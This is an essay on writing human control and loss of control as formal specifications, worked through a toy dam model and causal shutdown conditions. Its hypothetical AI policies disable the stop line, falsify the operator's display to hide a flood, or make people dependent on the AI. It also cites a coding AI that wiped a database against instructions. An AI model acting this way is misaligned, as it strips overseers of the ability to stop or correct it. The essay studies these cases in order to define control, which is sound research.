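# Writing human control and loss of control as formal conditions on a world model

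## World models, specifications and a worked example

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as a written description requires. Engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers, compilers and small operating-system kernels. A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof covers every input the description allows. But someone has to write the description. For a program that sorts a list, two lines are enough to say that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. For an AI system that acts among people, the description has to include a good part of the world and state in mathematics what the people want to protect.

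Many of them want to protect their own control over the system. Nobody can prove that "humans stay in control" as stated, though the demand is clear enough in conversation, because a world model contains no quantity called "control". Someone has to define the condition using quantities the model does contain, and there are several conflicting ways to do this.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, often with people who try to provoke bad behaviour. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone will not remove this uncertainty for dangerous systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A self-driving car may cover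 a million miles without an intervention, but that record is no longer a reliable guide to its safety if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A system that can recognise a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

Their alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the possible states of the world and of how actions change them. A safety specification is the formal condition that the AI system must meet in that model. A verifier is the procedure that proves the specification holds, or that bounds the probability that it fails. In symbols, let S be the set of world states, A the set of the AI's actions and O the set of its observations. Then:

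- A policy π takes the history of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action: π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A).
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).
- A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier computes ψ(π, m), or encloses it in a range.

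The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output falls within a permissible range, which society should ideally set by collective deliberation. An ordinary proof of safety is the case where the probability of failure is zero.

The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Each distribution describes ordinary chance, while the set represents Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no one can assign probabilities. The specification takes the whole policy and the whole world model as inputs, so it can depend on what the AI would have done in situations that never arose, which is important for control.

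*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the simplest case of mismatch. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, so even a flawless proof can give a poor guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a monitor that compares the model with events while the system runs, and a backup controller that can take over when the two diverge.

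### What a specification may contain

Much AI safety research specifies what a system should do with a reward function, a rule that awards points for what happens, and the system tries to collect as many points as it can. Dalrymple and colleagues allow bounded reward functions as a special case, along with richer languages. Temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and its probabilistic versions can require, for example, that with probability at least 0.999 a gate stays shut until the operator confirms the order. A counterfactual query concerns a history that did not occur, such as whether the machine would have stopped if the operator had pressed the button. A hyperproperty is a condition on a whole set of histories. One example is that the operator's choice makes a difference, which can only be shown by comparing at least two histories.

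Reward functions typically cannot express such conditions, but the case of control suggests why a designer would want them. Whether a person was in control depends partly on what would have happened had they chosen otherwise, and a reward function scores only what did happen. A designer can deduct points for every state in which the operator is powerless, but identifying those states requires first working out what would happen if the operator chose differently.

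The scheme also excludes scores with no upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has nothing left to optimise. They worry about further optimisation because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. A proxy for "harm" may track harm well in ordinary use but diverge from it when a capable planner tries to satisfy the proxy.

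Some specifications are much harder to write than others, and they grade specifications from level 0, which is none at all, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written conditions for limited properties are at level 3. Their near-term targets include AI hardware with a provable remote kill switch, because that condition is simple. Human control in any fuller sense is not so simple to specify, and none of the eight applications they sketch, from code translation to climate stabilisation, uses it as the specification.

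### People inside the model

An AI system that deals with people needs a world model that includes them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose nondeterminism, in the automata-theory sense. The modeller lists a person's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one. For a driver, the list might be every reaction time between half a second and three seconds.

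The proof then needs a sensible list of what a person might do, but no theory of psychology. If the list contains everything a person could physically do, perhaps no useful AI system can pass. If it is short, it may omit what the person actually does. The choice of list is a substantive assumption about people, even though it looks technical, and in the example below it reverses a verdict.

### Where the work stands

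Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backs a programme on these lines called Safeguarded AI with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the plan had changed because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon supply many of the skills that the programme had meant to pay a specialist team to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reported that £18 million had moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers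 less likely than before. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A few weeks later Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics. A small program can check the proofs, but no program can check whether the specifications and semantics describe the right thing, so people have to trust them. Ammann concludes that,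 across the whole field, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up.

Both results concern software, where the "world" is a processor and its inputs. Even there, the Claude proofs cover only particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) noted. World models of rivers, markets or people are much further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to construct. *AI in a vat* (2025) studies how the computing power needed for faithful simulation limits what anyone can test in a world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that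 agents learn their models from experience while building a symbolic version fit for proofs. But a learned model that predicts well may still be unsafe to plan with. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, traces how an error in observation, memory or evaluation can pass into decisions and persist through later updates.

So the specification is an increasingly large share of what remains to be done, and for human control the field has no agreed one.

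### States, traces and predicates

The simplest world model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a rule giving the states that can follow each one. A state assigns a value to each of the model's variables, such as the water level or the position of a switch. A policy, or strategy, is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Once every agent has a policy and the outcomes of all chance events are fixed, the model runs through one complete sequence of states, called a trace.

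A state predicate is a condition that is true or false of a single state. The term has a narrow and a wide sense, and much confusion about control comes from mixing them up. In the narrow sense, the predicate's truth depends only on the current values of the variables, as with "the tank is full". In the wide sense, it may also depend on what could happen next, as with "the tank could be full within an hour". The second example is still true or false of the present state, but evaluating it requires the transition rule as well as the current values.

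"No collision" is a model specification of the narrow kind. If x and y are the positions of two cars on a road, the condition might be |x − y| ≥ 2 metres, and the verifier has to show that it holds in every state the system can reach. The condition refers only to positions, which any traffic model already includes.

The statement "humans are in control" does not correspond to any variable in a world model, and official definitions of loss of control, which are written in ordinary prose, do not identify one either. A modeller could add a variable called human_control and prove that it always equals 1, but the proof would be only as good as the rule that sets the variable, and writing that rule is the original problem. The obvious physical stand-ins are also not enough, because an operator may be sitting at a powered console with a finger near the button when the button does nothing.

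### The reservoir

A small model of a dam makes it possible to compare candidate conditions. Dams are among the critical infrastructure that Dalrymple and colleagues would like to secure by these methods. The model has one AI, which runs the gates, and one human operator. At each step, the operator picks Stop or Wait while the AI makes its move. There are six states.

| State | If the operator picks Stop | If the operator picks Wait |
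|---|---|---|
| NORMAL: all is well | HALTED | the AI moves to FAULT, FALSE or CUT, or stays |
| FAULT: heading for a flood, and the display shows it | HALTED | the AI stays or floods |
| FALSE: heading for a flood, but the display looks normal | HALTED | the AI stays or floods |
| CUT: the stop line is dead | no effect: the AI stays, floods or halts itself | the same |
| HALTED | final | final |
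| FLOODED | final | final |

In NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, Stop leads to HALTED whatever the AI does in the same step. The operator presses Stop whenever the display shows a fault, and at no other time. The example treats HALTED as harmless, which is a simplification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, and switching off a real dam's controller might be too.

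The first specification requires only that the state is never FLOODED. Whether an AI meets it depends on the AI's policy, and sometimes on which operator behaviours the modeller allows. Four policies illustrate different cases.

| What the AI does | Trace when the operator follows the rule | Could some other operator behaviour end in a flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in NORMAL | NORMAL, NORMAL, NORMAL, … | No |
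| Moves to FAULT, then tries to flood | NORMAL, FAULT, HALTED | Yes: waiting in FAULT |
| Moves to FALSE, then tries to flood | NORMAL, FALSE, FLOODED | Yes, and so does the rule itself |
| Moves to CUT and stays there | NORMAL, CUT, CUT, … | No |

For the AI that heads for FAULT, a verifier can work as follows. It starts with the set {NORMAL} and adds every state that can come next, which gives {NORMAL, FAULT}. From FAULT the rule-following operator presses Stop, so the set grows to {NORMAL, FAULT, HALTED}. Another round adds nothing, FLOODED is not in the set, and the proof is complete. Now let the operator do anything at all. Waiting in FAULT becomes possible, FLOODED enters the set, and the verifier returns the trace NORMAL, FAULT, FLOODED as a counterexample. The AI and the dam are the same in both runs. Only the list of human behaviours has changed. (Real models have far too many states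 for such a search, so researchers look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property and which a computer can check cheaply.)

The model can also include chance. Suppose the AI normally stays in NORMAL but slips into FALSE with probability 0.001 at each step, and floods the valley one step later. The rule-following operator never notices. The valley is still dry after 101 steps only if the AI did not slip in any of the first 100, which has probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. ψ returns a number of this kind. It is up to the people downstream to decide whether 0.905 is acceptable.

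The example also shows a problem with the general definition, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which takes the AI's action as an input but not the operator's. When the AI tries to flood from FAULT, the model returns the set containing "HALTED for certain" and "FLOODED for certain", but the set doesn't show that the operator's choice determines which one happens. This omission doesn't matter for proving that the valley stays dry, but we need that information to tell whether the operator has any say. The table of states therefore has a separate column for the operator's choice. As a formula, the next state is δ(s, h, a), where s is the present state, h the operator's choice and a the AI's move.

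With h restored, we can define a wide predicate that is true when the operator picking Stop now would make the next state HALTED whatever the AI does. It is true in NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, trivially true in HALTED, and false in CUT and FLOODED. In the four states where the dam is still running, it agrees with the narrow predicate "the stop line is live", but this is a coincidence of the small model. If the gates were slower, a Stop in FALSE would come too late to keep the valley from flooding. The wide predicate would then be false in that state, even though every variable would have the same value as before and the line would still be live.

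Neither predicate can replace the condition on floods. The AI that moves to CUT and stays there never floods anyone, so it passes the first specification for every possible operator, even though no operator can stop it from the second step on. The AI that moves to FALSE and then floods leaves the stop button working until the flood. Requiring that the display never show a fault would not catch this second AI, because it can fully meet that requirement by moving to FALSE.

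In the state FALSE, the button works and the operator has every reason to press it, but the display is wrong, so the operator cannot know that. Some readers of the table will say that the operator was in control and made a mistake, while others will say that control was already lost when the display became inaccurate. The transitions are the same under both interpretations, so the model cannot be used to choose between them.

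## Deciding what human control should mean

Readers who disagree about FALSE mean different things by "control". Regulators and researchers do too. Most of them have defined *loss* of control rather than control, and their definitions differ even on whether a broken stop line that a crew can mend in an hour counts as loss of control. Anyone writing a specification has to choose a meaning first, because that choice determines which variables the formula is about.

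### What the official definitions cover

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as AI running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore Consensus uses almost the same wording, with "human control" in place of "anyone's control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess and reduce. It describes this risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

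Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, searched these and many other definitions for a common one but did not find it. Other industries did not supply one either. In car safety, "loss of control" can mean a skid, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. They illustrate how far apart the European and international wordings are with a real incident in which an AI coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This was arguably loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It was not loss of control under the international wording, because regaining control was simple.

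The difference is easy to write down. Let C be the set of states in which people are in control, by whatever test one prefers. For any state s, let R(s) be the least cost at which people can bring the world from s back into C, with R(s) = ∞ if they cannot do it at all. Under the European wording, people have lost control in every state outside C. Under the international wording, they have lost it only where R(s) is very large or infinite. Suppose the test is a working stop. A dead stop line that a crew can quickly repair then puts the dam outside C with a small R(s), and the two definitions disagree. (The six-state model has no repair crew. Nothing the operator does leads out of CUT, so R(CUT) is infinite and the definitions agree there.)

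Stix and colleagues noticed that "no clear path" doesn't specify whether a recovery that is possible but extremely costly counts as a clear path. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, resolved this by requiring that, for control to count as lost, regaining it must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between those two conditions.

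Stix and colleagues propose a three-level scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a cost on. They graded these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but containable, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

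This may help an official decide which incidents deserve attention, but I doubt it helps much with a specification. The same dollar estimate stands for both severity and persistence, so the scale as plotted cannot represent an event that is mild and permanent. Damage is also a poor guide to control, because the AI that moves to CUT and then runs the dam faultlessly causes no damage, although nobody can stop it.

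And none of these definitions says what C is, beyond words such as "oversight" and "ability" that need defining in their turn.

### Control over the AI and control over outcomes

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also complain that writers discuss loss of control at length without establishing what control people had before. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. This definition excludes faster-than-light travel, which is not plausibly attainable, winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating, and the sunrise, which is a foregone conclusion.

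The AI does not appear in this definition. The European wording is about control over the AI, while Chin and colleagues mean control over outcomes, and someone can have either without the other. A dam operator may be able to halt the AI at any moment, but the valley may still flood in a storm that no human crew could manage. A town downstream may have no access to the AI but own levees and pumps strong enough to keep it dry whatever the AI does.

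The best argument for aiming at control over the AI is that people can be wrong about what they want, or can disagree about it. A working way to stop the AI is useful both to the farmers who want the reservoir full and to the town that wants it low, and it remains useful when they discover that the designers wrote down the wrong water level. Control also doesn't depend on the AI having good aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that an AI which robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable, but that safety measures might also keep a badly aimed one under control. Finally, the control condition is easier to model and test because it concerns a few variables close to the machine.

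However, "directing" a system is a much less clear notion than shutting it down. Uuk and colleagues recount the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that no system can obey every order, since one possible order is "Disobey my orders". A system that takes orders literally is also unsafe. If developers let it interpret orders sensibly, it becomes safer in that respect, but people can predict it less well and so have less control over it.

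The best argument for defining human control as control over outcomes is that people want control for the sake of outcomes. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. They also describe losses of control in which no AI takes anything over. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence have lost some of their ability to do justice, even if every AI involved has a working off switch. Cyberneticians would say that such a court lacks requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets. Control over the AI is also not obviously good in itself. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that control over oneself is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. Their framework leaves room for humanity to keep control of the things it cares about without directly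 controlling AI systems.

I find this argument convincing about what matters, but the definition is hard to turn into a formula because Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and the people setting the goal. One possible translation uses a list of goals, a probability p and a deadline T. A person is in control if, for each goal G on the list, they have a strategy that brings the world into G by time T with probability at least p, and the probability of reaching G by T would be below p if they did nothing.

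The result of the test then depends on what is on the list. If the list includes only what people can plausibly attain now, it shrinks as they lose power, and they keep passing the test. A prisoner who has learned to want only what is in the cell would also pass. The modeller can avoid this by fixing the list in advance or by comparing it with what people could have attained without the AI.

The clause about foregone conclusions also causes trouble. An AI that keeps the valley dry without being asked has made a dry valley a foregone conclusion, unless we count the AI as the operator's instrument. Chin and colleagues require that people be able to *re*-set their goals, which suggests a better test. In CUT the valley may stay dry for years, but an operator who one day wants the reservoir drained for an inspection cannot get it drained.

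### Four questions for any definition

Any definition of control has to specify four things: who holds control, over what, against which opposing moves, and for how long or how recoverably. In a formula, these become a set of agents, a set of variables or target states, a range of actions by everyone else, and a time limit or recovery condition. Existing definitions specify only some of these. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, based on whether an operator can still constrain unwanted outcomes or restore an earlier safe state.

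| Definition | Who | Over what | Against which moves | How recoverably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | anyone | AI systems | not stated | a loss only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | humans | a model | not stated, beyond "reliably" | not stated |
| Institute for Security and Technology | the human operator | outcomes, and the system's state | not stated | the operator can restore an earlier safe state |
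| Chin and colleagues | any person or group that can set goals | whatever states they aim for | disturbances from the surroundings | people can keep re-setting goals |

A definition of human control has to specify who has the control. An AI that perfectly obeys one dictator is not outside *anyone's* control, so under the international definition no loss of control has occurred, whatever has happened to everybody else. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view, which may differ from the public's. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to somebody, and that one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. One established meaning of control doesn't require a person at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a tradition in safety engineering in which a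 system is under control as long as a controller, human or machine, keeps it within its safety constraints. By that standard, the AI in CUT that runs the dam well has the dam under control.

A definition of human control should say what the control is over. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power over someone is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

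These would need different variables in a model, and they can occur separately. A well-fed population with no say in anything is disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Rule by a single human dictator is not disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, because a human still shapes society. Domination has two versions, depending on whether AI systems must use their power over people or need only have it. A verifier checking for the second version has to examine what the AI *could* do, because no record of good behaviour can rule it out.

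A stop button that works only when the AI cooperates is of little use, so a cautious designer will require it to work against every move available to the AI. This requirement addresses what the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It does not address passive loss of control, in which, as Uuk and colleagues explain, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the AI, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to realistically oversee. The AI makes no opposing move in this case, so a condition that considers only the AI's moves will be satisfied even though people have lost control.

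The 2026 edition limits its section on loss of control to the active kind, apart from a footnote on the passive kind, and discusses related matters under human autonomy. In one study cited there, after three months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In another, an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Neither result shows a society losing control, but a dam operator with a button that can counter anything the AI does may still be too out of practice to know when to press it. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect something similar to happen to whole institutions.

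A definition of human control should also say how long control may lapse and what counts as recovery. Barrett and colleagues report a disagreement over whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a dangerous condition that may lead to one. If it is a harm in itself, every minute with a dead stop line is harmful. If it is only dangerous, a short lapse may be tolerable provided that people regain control before anything goes wrong, and the specification can set a deadline for doing so. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which doesn't stand the fallen ones up again. Similarly, pressing Stop at the dam leads to HALTED and never back to NORMAL, so the operator can interrupt harm but cannot restore the earlier state.

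### Power that people hand over willingly

People often let capable machines decide things for them, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how far this should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive much less. Likewise, if an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational, or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

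Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he accused Axios of blurring the distinction between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a specific task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even where giving them up would be more efficient. Axios stood by its story. Castro observes that the stated positions of Altman and Amodei are closer than the quarrel suggests. Neither man was offering a definition, but anyone writing one has to decide whether people have lost a power that they gave away freely and could take back.

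Bales gives an example that suggests people can delegate decisions without losing control. A basketball team lets its coach decide on training and positions, for the players' own good and with their consent. The coach has power over the players, but it would be wrong to call them disempowered. As Uuk and colleagues summarize him, Yampolskiy takes the opposite view that fully delegating decisions to an AI is loss of control, because the AI then pursues goals on its own and no longer follows people's commands or intentions.

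"Freely" and "could take back" are different conditions, though the debate tends to conflate them. The first depends on whether people consented in the past, and the second on whether they could take the power back in the future. Suppose two towns have identical dams run by identical AIs, but one town voted for the arrangement and the other was tricked into it. Their models may have exactly the same states and transitions from now on, so any condition defined only on present and future possibilities must give the same result for both towns. If consent is to matter, the modeller has to record it in the state or write a condition on whole histories.

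I think revocable delegation should count as keeping control, mostly because it can be revoked. Someone in a self-driving car has given up the steering but still chooses the destination and can get out. Chin and colleagues would say that the passenger has lost control at a lower level but kept it at a higher one. Revocability also seems to me the best reason for Amodei's distinction. A person can hand over a task and keep the power to take it back. But government includes the power to decide who may take back what, so whoever hands over government may also be handing over the means of revoking that decision.

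Even the revocable kind is open to objections. Skills fade, as the clinicians' did, so people may be unable in ten years to take back a power they could take back this year. Consent is also weak when people give it only because they see no alternative. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says people in the industry accept that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", and they don't necessarily think it good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an AI developer who disliked the prospect of permanent human disempowerment but could see no other option after superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose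 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which might at least keep revocation feasible.

If people knowingly and permanently give power away, they have lost control under nearly any definition, even if they had every right to do it and live better afterwards. Bales separates whether people are disempowered from whether that is bad, and a specification of control should do the same.

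### Eight test cases

The following cases are set at or near the dam, and each poses a problem for at least one plausible definition. I have no survey data, so the verdicts are my guesses at what most people would say. The exception is "Used stop", where the verdict is a requirement, and any definition that counts that case as a loss of control is wrong.

| Case | What happens | Likely verdict, and where people divide |
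|---|---|---|
| Dead stop line | The AI disables the stop line and goes on running the dam well. | Control lost. Those who care only about a dry valley may disagree, and so may those who know that a crew can soon mend the line. |
| Falsified display | The stop works, but the AI makes the display look normal while it heads for a flood. | Control lost. Anyone who equates control with a working button will call it the operator's mistake. |
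| Indispensable AI | The stop works, but the region has come to depend on the AI so heavily that using it would do grave harm. | Control mostly lost. People divide over how high the price of stopping must be before the option no longer counts. |
| Free delegation | A well-informed operator, under no pressure, lets the AI run the gates and can take them back at any time. | Control kept. Opinions divide when the operator's skills fade, or when the AI is governing the town and not just the gates. |
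| One ruler | The AI obeys one person completely, and nobody else has any say. | The public has lost control. Those who ask only whether some human controls the AI will say that control is intact. |
| Used stop | The operator wants the AI to halt and presses Stop, and the AI halts for good. | Control kept, with hardly any dissent, even though the operator has no further choices in HALTED. |
| Unlabelled controls | The operator's levers could produce any outcome, but nobody knows which lever does what. | Not in control. Some will disagree if the operator can find out by trial and error without doing damage. |
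| Slow erosion | Each year people leave a little more to the AI, always willingly, until nobody can run the dam without it. | Control lost by the end. People divide over when it happened, and over whether a series of free choices can add up to a loss. |

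## Defining control by intervening on human decisions

Several of the eight cases depend on an event that never happens. When the AI disables the stop line and runs the dam well, the operator has no reason to press Stop, so the dam's log is identical to that of a dam with a working line. Causal models precisely define what would have happened if the operator had pressed Stop anyway. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used them to define control over an AI system's shutdown and to prove what the definition guarantees.

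### Setting a variable by hand

A structural causal model has a list of variables and, for most of them, a function that computes the variable's value from other variables and a source of randomness specific to that variable. An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. It can therefore affect variables that depend on X, but not the variables that normally cause X. A *soft* intervention replaces the function with a different function instead of a constant, which is useful for representing a person who starts to behave differently.

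Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, combine this with an older kind of diagram from decision analysis. In their structural causal influence model, some variables are decisions, which have no function that sets their values until someone chooses a policy. The model also contains utility variables, which score the outcome, and specifies what each decision-maker can observe. Once every decision has a policy, the result is an ordinary causal model, and we can intervene on it.

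One round at the dam, starting in NORMAL, fits this form:

- D1, the AI's first move: stay in NORMAL, or go to FAULT, FALSE or CUT.
- Y, the display: shows a fault if D1 is FAULT, and otherwise looks normal.
- H, the operator's choice: 0 (Stop) if the display shows a fault, and otherwise 1 (Wait).
- D2, the AI's second move: run the dam, flood the valley or, in CUT only, halt itself.
- S, shutdown: 0 if the operator pressed Stop on a live line or the AI halted itself, and otherwise 1.
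- U, the operator's utility: 1 if the dam runs safely, 0 after a shutdown, −100 after a flood.

The utilities are arbitrary. Unlike in the original six-state model, the AI can see the button before its second move, but this only matters in CUT.

Now take the AI that moves to CUT and runs the dam. The operator sees a normal display and waits, so the event "the operator pressed Stop and the AI carried on" has probability zero. Under do(H = 0), the operator presses Stop whatever the display shows. S stays at 1 because the line is dead, which reveals a fault that could not be detected from the log.

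Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, suggests that controllability presumably means the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the agent does. This is only a minimum condition, because an AI that did the opposite of every instruction would also meet it.

The same models can also help show what an AI would be motivated to do. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy reacts to it. A designer would like a shutdown button to have one. The diagram of arrows is sometimes enough to rule this out. If no path of useful observations leads from the button to the AI's decision, the AI can act optimally while ignoring the button. If there is such a path, a response incentive is possible but not guaranteed.

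### A free choice or a predictable one

The dam's list contains a function for the operator, who presses Stop when the display shows a fault. Carey and Everitt likewise treat the human's request as the output of a function. A modeller could instead make H a decision and leave its policy open, like the AI's.

Leaving the human's decision open seems more respectful of human freedom, but the modeller still has to specify how the person will choose. Game theorists usually assume that the person chooses well. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that is unsure what a rational human wants will let that human switch it off, because the human's choice is evidence of what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews work showing that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the AI is overconfident, and that an AI acting on inferred preferences can serve an error-prone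 human better than one that follows literal orders. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each player private observations, and includes an example in which a better-informed human leads the AI to defer less often under optimal play. *The Oversight Game* (2025) keeps the human as a player but doesn't have the AI learn the human's preferences, and studies when to use limited oversight.

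A function for H can describe any person, including a gullible one, and it lets the modeller draw an arrow from the AI's first move to the person's request. Without such an arrow, the model cannot represent an AI that talks people out of pressing the button. This requires a model of human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubted anyone could make both accurate and open to inspection.

How much this matters depends on which part of the definition one is checking.

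### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A *shutdown problem*, in Carey and Everitt's sense, is a causal influence model containing the path D1 → H → D2 → S → U, possibly with other variables in between. The AI acts (D1), the human makes a request (H), the AI acts again (D2), the system shuts down or doesn't (S), and the human is better or worse off (U). H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the AI and any other agents it created have shut down.

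Keeping D2 and S separate is useful because an AI may decide to obey but be unable to, having already handed its work to agents that won't stop, or may decide to disobey but fail because the human has unplugged it.

Let x be everything the human can observe when making the request, and let U₀ be the utility the human would get if someone forced a shutdown at that point (do(S = 0)). All probabilities and expectations assume the AI's actual policy π.

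- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI certainly shuts down when the request is set by hand to "shut down".
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then H = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, the actual course of events is expected to be worse than stopping. This must hold with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no net harm on average.

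A policy that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt intend this as a version of corrigibility, the term that Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an AI that accepts correction and doesn't undermine it. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that does not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive, which would take a theory of intentions to formalise. Shutdown instructability concerns only behaviour, so it is easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the AI or assume that it maximises anything.

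The results for five policies at the dam are below. For the fifth, we also assume that the AI can make the region so dependent on it that a shutdown is worth −50 instead of 0.

| What the AI does | Obedient? | Operator vigilant? | Cautious? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in NORMAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Moves to FAULT, then tries to flood | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Moves to FALSE, then floods | Yes | No | Yes | −100 |
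| Moves to CUT, then runs the dam well | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Makes the region dependent, then runs the dam at a loss of 10 | Yes | Yes | No | −10 |

The AI that heads for FAULT meets the definition of shutdown instructability even though it is trying to flood the valley, because the display is accurate and the operator stops it. The definition applies to an AI only relative to a particular human, so the same AI may not meet it with a different operator.

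The operator facing the false display fails vigilance even though they followed their rule. The expectation in the vigilance condition uses the AI's actual policy, whether or not the operator knows it. Since this AI always floods behind a normal display, a normal display is a reason to press Stop. FALSE therefore counts as a failure of control, which settles the disagreement about that case. Carey and Everitt require the AI's policy to ensure vigilance.

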